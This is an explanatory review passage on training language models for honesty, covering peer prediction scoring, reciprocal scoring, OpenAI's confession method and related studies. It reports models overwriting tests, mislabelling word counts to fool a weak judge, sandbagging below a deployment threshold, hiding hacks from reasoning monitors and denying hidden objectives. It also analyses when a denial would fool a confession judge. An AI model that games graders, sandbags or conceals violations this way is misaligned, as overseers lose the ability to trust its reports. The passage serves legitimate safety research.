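The proof has two parts. If one participant deviates, the expert's forecasts become less accurate on average, and the participant's score can't rise. If everyone deviates, the expert learns to interpret the new reports, and each participant's score becomes a sum of mutual informations. Transforming answers can't increase mutual information, so no joint strategy beats honesty, though a one-to-one relabelling ties with honesty, as in the two-agent example.

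The proof of the second claim also covers only participants, although the theorem refers to all agents. The paper proposes paying experts by the log score for their predictions, so an expert would earn the most if every participant gave the same predictable answer. This gap doesn't affect the experiments, which didn't train the experts, but it matters for the suggestion that these payments could keep future experts trustworthy.

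The second theorem drops the shared distribution. Each agent's beliefs are instead an independent draw from one population of possible beliefs. Two constants limit how much the beliefs can vary: I₀ bounds how far one participant's answer can shift the log-probability of another's, and L₀ bounds how far two agents' log-probabilities for the same answer can differ. With probability 1 − δ, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating from honesty, provided that the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

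(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

where |A| is the number of possible answers. The theorem applies to a variant of the algorithm that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logs.

For multiple-choice questions with four options, I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. Even this ε is larger than the 0.066 that an honest agent earns in the two-agent example. Smaller groups may work, since the condition is only sufficient, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the main training experiment, which used four participants and one expert.

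#### The training test

Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to undo the damage without using any true answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. The researchers paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each question, then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

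This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking SmolLM-135M, or even a 7-billion-parameter model, to grade the answers directly. The result is impressive for such a small expert, but three of the four participants were honest, so the task was mainly to identify the one that was not. The same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model, so it seems to have restored earlier honest behaviour without raising accuracy above its original level.

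Qiu and colleagues describe the result as evidence that peer prediction withstands optimisation pressure, but the evidence is weak because they computed all the scores before training began. The policy could not try new answers, have them scored and learn to exploit the expert, as it could in reinforcement learning.

#### Small experts against large deceivers

A second set of experiments tested whether scores could distinguish honest from deceptive answers by the same model. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size ratio exceeded 100, and it generally worked better as the ratio grew. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a weaker expert can work out less of the answer alone and so relies more on the source, which means a misleading source does more damage to its predictions.

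The pattern has exceptions. When one copy of Qwen2.5-7B was honest and another was deceptive, the honest copy received the higher score on 78.5% of questions with a 360-million-parameter expert, 44.3% with a 3-billion-parameter expert (worse than chance), and 74.1% with a 7-billion-parameter expert.

Detecting deliberate deception is also easier than detecting error. The next table shows how strongly scores correlated with whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

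| Size of expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Judge model | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but this doesn't explain the negative values. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones, so replacing a small expert with a better model could make the reward worse. The researchers recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth in practice.

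Results also varied by subject. Across topics, the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method worked best in subjects where answers are often easy to check without it.

Most of the deceivers were models instructed to give convincing false answers. Qiu and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, and found a similar pattern. When two or more of four Llama participants were deceptive and the expert was Mistral-7B, the deceptive answers scored higher than the honest ones. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. No experiment tested deceivers that coordinated, or questions on which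 every participant sincerely believed the same falsehood.

### Forecasts that nobody can resolve

Some forecasts will never have an outcome to be scored against. Nobody can observe how many people would have died in a pandemic under a policy that the government didn't adopt, and surrogate scoring has no obvious stand-in for that number. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which divides accurate forecasters into two groups, asks each person to predict the median forecast of the other group, and pays larger prizes for closer predictions.

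This method rewards agreement, so it depends on people expecting the others to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all their answers match. It is an equilibrium for them all to answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the careful work, and that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, only the last is still an equilibrium.

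Their formal model gives each forecaster the payoff

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f is the forecast, θ the truth, f̄ the average forecast, and C(e) the cost of effort e. The weight α reflects how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is set by the prize. Each forecaster receives an independent, unbiased estimate of θ, which is also the best guess of what the others will say. Both of the first two terms therefore favour reporting it. If all the estimates share a bias, the forecasters will agree on the same wrong number and still collect their prizes.

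A forecaster with private information faces a similar problem, because using it may move the forecast away from everyone else's. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. Large teams help less with an insight that people tend to miss for the same reason.

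In a randomised experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about a month ahead. The researchers measured each person's error in standard deviations from the average of a control group that had no reward for accuracy, so lower numbers are better. The median was −0.53 for people scored against the outcomes, −0.52 for those under reciprocal scoring, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61).

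This is good evidence that the method can motivate people to make an effort. But the people under reciprocal scoring were predicting an expert panel's forecasts, which they had good reason to expect would be accurate. The experiment doesn't show how well the method works when equally uninformed people predict each other, or when the best experts are wrong.

Experts can be wrong together. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposed reciprocal scoring for long-range forecasts of catastrophes, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a large tournament on existential risk used it for some of its prizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews that tournament's first resolved questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding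 forecasting records, had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and domain experts had given 8.6%. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was.

If reciprocal scoring had used the superforecasters' 2.3% as its target, with a penalty equal to the squared distance, a forecaster who said 60% would have received a penalty of 0.33, and one who said 5% a penalty of less than 0.001. Scored against the actual outcome, their penalties would have been 0.16 and 0.90. The reciprocal score would have ranked them in the wrong order, and nobody could discover such an error on a question that never resolves.

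### From equilibrium to gradient descent

Qiu and colleagues argue that training on peer prediction scores gives models an incentive to become honest and informative. Their theorems establish the weaker claim that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can score higher by being the only one to change its behavior. Gradient descent starts from the models' existing behavior and reinforces whatever currently scores higher, so it may not reach that equilibrium.

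In the two-agent example, whether training encourages honesty depends on how many reports are honest at the start. Suppose a share h of reports are honest and the rest are lies, with rewards fixed as in the table. An honest report earns 0.066h − 0.205(1 − h) on average, and a lie earns 0.066(1 − h) − 0.205h. Honesty earns a higher reward only if h is above one half. Below that, training would make the models less honest. The experiment with Mistral-7B as the expert fits this pattern, since deception became advantageous once half of the participants were deceptive.

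Automatic "yes" answers can also take over from a smaller starting share. If the other reports are honest, always saying "yes" becomes the better strategy once about 26% of reports are automatic "yes" answers. Recalculating the probabilities would remove this incentive, but the scoring would then no longer punish a consistent lone liar.

Ordinary language models probably start well above one half on simple factual questions, which favours honesty. They may start below one half on questions where earlier training rewarded flattery or concealment, and peer prediction would then reinforce the flattery or concealment that a developer wants to remove.

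In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. But when copies of one model produce all the reports, each training update changes every agent at once. A lie that is rare and earns less reward at first can become the convention if enough updates happen to favour it, and the reward then reinforces it.

Agents can also settle on a profitable convention without planning to. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which language models setting prices for competing sellers arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, as simpler learning algorithms had done earlier. The survey attributes this to the learning process and notes that the classical conditions for resisting collusion don't cover it. Pricing differs from factual reporting, so this evidence is only suggestive, but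 it is a reason not to assume that models must communicate to collude.

Shared training data causes a problem even if every model is honest. The method from Qiu and colleagues subtracts whatever the expert could predict without the source, so it rewards participants only for information that they share and the expert lacks. On a hard question, that information may be the right answer or a misconception that they all learned from the same text. A weaker expert can predict less, so the method can reward more of both.

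A developer could reduce these risks by using participants from different model families and checking a random sample of their answers, so that the group starts with a known honest majority. Neither step helps much when a model reports on its own conduct or reasons. A second model usually has no independent evidence of why the first gave an answer, so it can't produce its own report for comparison. If the second model can read the logs, it can check the first model's report directly, and the developer no longer needs peer prediction.

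## Rewarding a separate confession for honesty alone

OpenAI asks a single model to report, after answering, whether it followed its instructions, and rewards that report, called a confession, only for honesty. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* in December 2025. It needs no labels showing which answers broke the rules, but it does need a judge that accepts true admissions more often than false denials. Judges seem to do this for blatant cheating, but probably not for violations they can't recognise even after reading an admission. Researchers disagree about whether training has made confessions more honest or only more thorough.

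### From answer to confession

According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the method works as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual graders reward the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession about that answer.
3. The model writes a report in three parts. It lists the instructions and objectives, explicit or implicit, that the answer should have met. It then assesses whether the answer met each one. Finally, it lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
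4. A separate judge model scores the report for the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the assessment and the coverage of the uncertainties.
5. That score trains only the confession and never changes the reward for the answer.

Suppose a coding model is told not to edit the tests, but it overwrites them and passes. An honest confession would list the instruction, state that the model broke it, and identify the command that overwrote the tests. The model keeps its reward for passing and earns a separate reward for confessing honestly. The judge needs no labels, so a developer can request confessions in any training task without building special tests of honesty.

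Although the method rewards the answer and the confession separately, the same weights produce both, so training on confessions could still change how the model answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that stay switched off while the model answers. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, however, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) count shared weights as an advantage, because the confession can draw on internal states from the original answer, including reasoning that the model never wrote down.

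### When honesty pays

Suppose the model has broken an instruction and knows it. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts a true admission, and d the probability that it accepts a false denial. If an accepted report earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, honesty pays when

a > d

If the judge's errors are random, a is 1 − FNR and d is FPR, so this is the familiar condition that J is above zero. As a judge of confessions, the example grader would give an average reward of 0.8 for an admission and 0.1 for a denial.

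Barak and colleagues apply the argument to a judge that a model can fool half the time. On a hard coding problem, a genuine attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so training favours the hack. If the judge of the confession is just as easy to fool, a false denial succeeds half the time (d = 0.5). But the model can show exactly how its hack works, so the chance that a true admission succeeds, a, could easily be higher than 0.5. If a is 0.9, a model that hacks earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 on average by admitting it and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 by denying it.

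The result depends on keeping the two rewards apart. Suppose instead that an accepted admission cancelled the answer's reward, whose average value is R. Honesty would then pay only if

a × (1 − R) > d

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.45 and the right side is 0.5, so the model would do better to deny the hack. The more a hack earns, the stronger the incentive to hide it. A developer who used confessions to find hacks and then penalised those answers during training would bring this incentive back.

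### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of what can happen when admitting a shortcut lowers a model's reward. It analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

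The 61% refers to words, so it overstates the loss of openness. The share of hacks that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative drop of 28%. But the number of silent hacks probably grew by more than these percentages suggest. If the total number of hacks rose by 26%, as suspicious features did, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although the runs were small. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Confession training goes further by rewarding the model for the admission.

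### Cheating, confusion and violations the judge can't see

The argument for confessions assumes that a true admission is easier to write than a convincing lie and easier to check than the original answer. Whether this is true depends on the violation.

Deliberate cheating is the best case for this method, because the model has the evidence and the judge only has to check one claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults. Barak and colleagues point out that more blatant cheating should be easier to prove.

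A model that misreads an ambiguous instruction can't admit to a mistake it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from this kind of honest confusion.

A model may also suspect a mistake without being sure. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that it broke an instruction, and the example grader judges its report. Claiming to have complied earns 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59 on average, while admitting a violation earns 0.31, so a yes-or-no report would hide the doubt. The model can mention its doubt in the list of uncertainties, but a stated probability scored with a proper scoring rule would capture it better.

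Cheating can also be hard to distinguish from confusion. *Trilemma* (2026) placed agents in a simulated company where honesty could conflict with confidentiality or with finishing the task, and found agents reasoning themselves into the view that a false claim was not a lie. A model that has done this might sincerely report that it did nothing wrong.

The hardest case is a violation that the judge would almost never find alone. Critics of the method give an example in which the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing subtle tampering, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it inaccurate. The table compares this with the other cases, using illustrative values.

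| Violation and judge | True admission accepted (a) | False denial accepted (d) | Report that pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear violation, example grader | 0.8 | 0.1 | Admission |
| Clear violation, judge fooled half the time | 0.9 | 0.5 | Admission |
| Subtle tampering, usually understood once explained | 0.95 | 0.999 | Denial |
| Subtle tampering, rarely understood even when explained | 0.2 | 0.999 | Denial |

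A model could also admit to something trivial and leave out the tampering, which would make the report look candid.

The developer could add a bonus B to the reward for an accepted admission of something serious. Honesty then earns more on average when a × (1 + B) > d. A bonus of just over 5% is enough in the third row, but the fourth row needs a B of about 4, which makes an accepted admission worth five times an ordinary report. With a bonus that large, a model that had done nothing wrong would earn more on average by confessing to an invented serious violation whenever the judge had more than about a 20% chance of believing it.

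OpenAI's researchers reply that a model can rarely be certain what it will get away with, so admitting a violation is usually the safer choice. They are also exploring heavier penalties for omissions and judges with more computing power than the policy. These changes lower d, which could be enough for the third row. They help less with the fourth row, where the judge has trouble recognising the violation.

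Confessions can therefore extend honest reporting from violations that a judge can find to violations that it can verify once someone points them out. This helps because verifying is often much easier than finding. When the judge can't verify a violation either, it has the same weakness as the graders in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and training rewards whatever report the judge will accept.

### The evidence from GPT-5 Thinking

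OpenAI trained a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking to confess, using relatively little computation and data. It then tested the model on tasks unlike those in training, designed to provoke hallucination, hacking, scheming and failures to follow instructions. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so it is lower than the share of misbehaviour that the model hid. If a model misbehaved in a tenth of cases, a 4.4% rate would mean that it hid nearly half of its violations. On average across the tests, GPT-5 Thinking confessed to about 74% of its misbehaviour. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that it confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 tests.

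The same summary breaks down the results of five hallucination tests. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. In another 11%, it confessed without having hallucinated, and in 42.2% it correctly confessed to nothing, so it wrongly confessed on about a fifth of its sound answers. Both rates are approximate because the four shares add up to only 95.3%.

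#### The word-count experiment

OpenAI also tested whether confessions stay honest when a weak model judges both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words, and the judge model was bad at counting.

The policy learned to put the required word count in brackets after each sentence, whether or not it was true. In Barak and colleagues' example, one sentence is labeled "(12)" but has 20 words. Such labels misled the judge more and more often, so it became less accurate at detecting answers that broke the rule. Yet the confessions improved under the same weak judge, and by the end they reported nearly every failure. In the example, the confession states that the answer did not comply and mentions the misleading labels.

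This is the best evidence for the method because it shows the two rewards favoring different behavior during actual training. The loophole in the answer's grader did not spread to the confession. But miscounted sentences are an easy case, since even a poor judge can check a specific sentence once the confession identifies it. OpenAI also didn't repeat the training without the confession reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much that reward contributed.

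### More honest or more thorough?

According to the original paper's abstract, honesty in confessions improves "modestly" with training. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before training, which left less room for improvement.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues published a follow-up using a somewhat improved version of the training. A judge model sorted confessions into five categories, from admitting that a specific bad behaviour had broken an objective to denying the behaviour outright. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but after misbehaving, the trained model more often named the failed objective, where the untrained model had often only said it was unsure.

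Confessions appeared to get worse on only one test, where fewer fell in the best category after training. The test measured sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. Under its stated rule, developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues read the missed cases and found that in most of them the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to stay below the limit.

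They describe these as borderline cases, which is fair if the aim is to find out what the model did. But motive distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary mistakes. Motives are hard to check, so the argument for confessions implies that confessions will work least well for them.

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic has worked on similar training, doubts that greater honesty explains the improvement. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answers, but no obvious reason to lie about it afterwards. OpenAI's researchers analyzed the errors and found no missed confession that looked deliberate. They later checked the model from before confession training and found none there either. Marks's best guess is that training made confessions more comprehensive.

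OpenAI's researchers partly agree. They note that the tests used a different judge from the one in training, with a specific question about each behaviour, so the model can't simply have learned the training judge's preferences. But they also observed that the training judge tended to prefer longer confessions, which are more likely to mention the right fault. False confessions rose slightly on some tests, which fits this explanation.

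Marks's interpretation is more convincing for the main tests, because training can't remove lies the model wasn't telling. A more thorough report is still useful to a developer, but it is weaker evidence about a model that has a reason to conceal something. A better test would be to train a model that lies in its confessions and see whether it stops.

Marks and OpenAI's researchers also disagree about the word-count experiment. Marks expects confessions would have stayed as good or even improved without the confession reward, because there is no evidence yet that models become more inclined to hide their hacks as they learn to hack. OpenAI's researchers expect accuracy would have stayed flat. Running the experiment without the confession reward would settle this.

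#### A small replication

An independent replication trained Qwen3-8B on the word-count task for 100 steps. The model's confessions became more honest, and they stayed honest when a system prompt warned that failed answers would count against it. But when a prompt ordered the model to claim full compliance, it confessed honestly in only about 3% of the cases where it had broken the rule.

The replication doesn't test the central argument, because a word-counting program scored the confessions. Honest confessions were bound to score higher under that reward. The model also didn't come up with the misleading labels itself, since the prompt told it to write a word count after each sentence.

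In a more informative side experiment, the prompt made models number every word before confessing, and most of the incorrect confessions disappeared. The models had mostly failed to check their work, which supports the view that thoroughness explains much of the variation in confessions.

#### Confessions and written reasoning

A developer can also look for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the confession, the reasoning or both. In many tests the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some cases the confession helped. In many of these tests, the monitor had to judge whether a hint had influenced the answer. Being influenced by a hint isn't necessarily a violation, so the comparison doesn't suit confessions well.

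A model's reasoning has an advantage over a confession because it can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. But OpenAI found in early tests that confessions still work when a model writes no reasoning.

### Training models to admit mistakes

A model can also learn to report on itself through ordinary fine-tuning, without a reward. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The assistant gives a wrong answer in half of them, but it always says truthfully afterwards whether its answer was correct.

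The researchers tested the model on longer tasks in which the system prompt included a hidden objective for the model and an instruction to keep it secret. In one task, the model had to book flights for visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even at a much higher price. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives admitted with the share of admissions that were true. The original model always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.98.

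Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. Giving the model an innocent cover story made no difference in three of the four tasks. But the model was just as likely as before to carry out the hidden objective. It also admitted to having the objective whether or not it had achieved it, so the test measures whether the model reports its instructions more than whether it reports what it did.

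This is a large effect from a small dataset, and unlike OpenAI's main tests, the study starts with a model that lies. But the effect seems to depend on an odd feature of the training, which first teaches the model to give wrong answers. An updated version of the study also tried training only the admissions, and the benefit nearly vanished. GPT-4.1 already admitted such mistakes every time, so the training had no dishonesty to correct. This supports Marks's argument that honesty training works only in situations where the model would otherwise have lied.

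Researchers at Anthropic compared several techniques in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, using five settings in which models say things they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65%, and fine-tuning on self-reports raised it to 52%.

They also tried to reserve a section of the output for honesty, which is close to what a confession is meant to be. No version of this training did better than making the assistant more honest in general and then asking for an honest section. The models told many of the same lies there they had learned to tell elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers remain cautiously optimistic about a separate channel, and reinforcement learning on a larger model may work better. But a separate reward evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will treat the confession differently from its other outputs.

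Researchers had trained or instructed the models to tell most of these lies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* instead used Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. General honesty fine-tuning was again among the most reliable ways to get true answers.

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment that trained models on either true or false labels of the author's gender, then gave them unrelated honesty tests. Training changed the models' answers about topics censored in China, but the change was the same whether the labels were true or false. A higher score after honesty training may therefore have little to do with the honesty of the examples, so a run with dishonest examples is a useful control.

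### False confessions and convincing accounts

Rewarding admissions makes little sense if models admit to things they never did. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. For four such traits, Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. These rates are imprecise because there were only 40 questions per trait, but the difference between the models is large.

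Such confessions can be detailed. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted misbehaviour described specific, sinister-sounding goals that came largely from the wording of the question. Models with planted quirks confessed at very different rates depending on the prompt. A judge should therefore require evidence from the logs before accepting an admission. Such evidence is easy to find for an edited test file but not for a claimed goal.

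Asking an untrained model for a separate report may also add little. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) found that when a model wrote a self-report in the same output as its answer, the report mostly repeated the answer's account. A confession may add more because it is written afterwards and rewarded separately, but this result is a reason to compare every confession with the answer it describes.

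*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative test from November 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 described its solutions using numbers slightly different from those in its code. The discrepancy hid a material change in what the code did. On a first reading, the descriptions made it look as if the graders had wrongly accused an honest model. A judge of confessions that didn't compare the numbers could make the same mistake and reward a false denial.

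In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour. Its accounts were ordinary answers, not separately rewarded confessions. But if a model can tell when a judge will score its confession, honest confessions in training are weaker evidence that it will confess when nobody is scoring.
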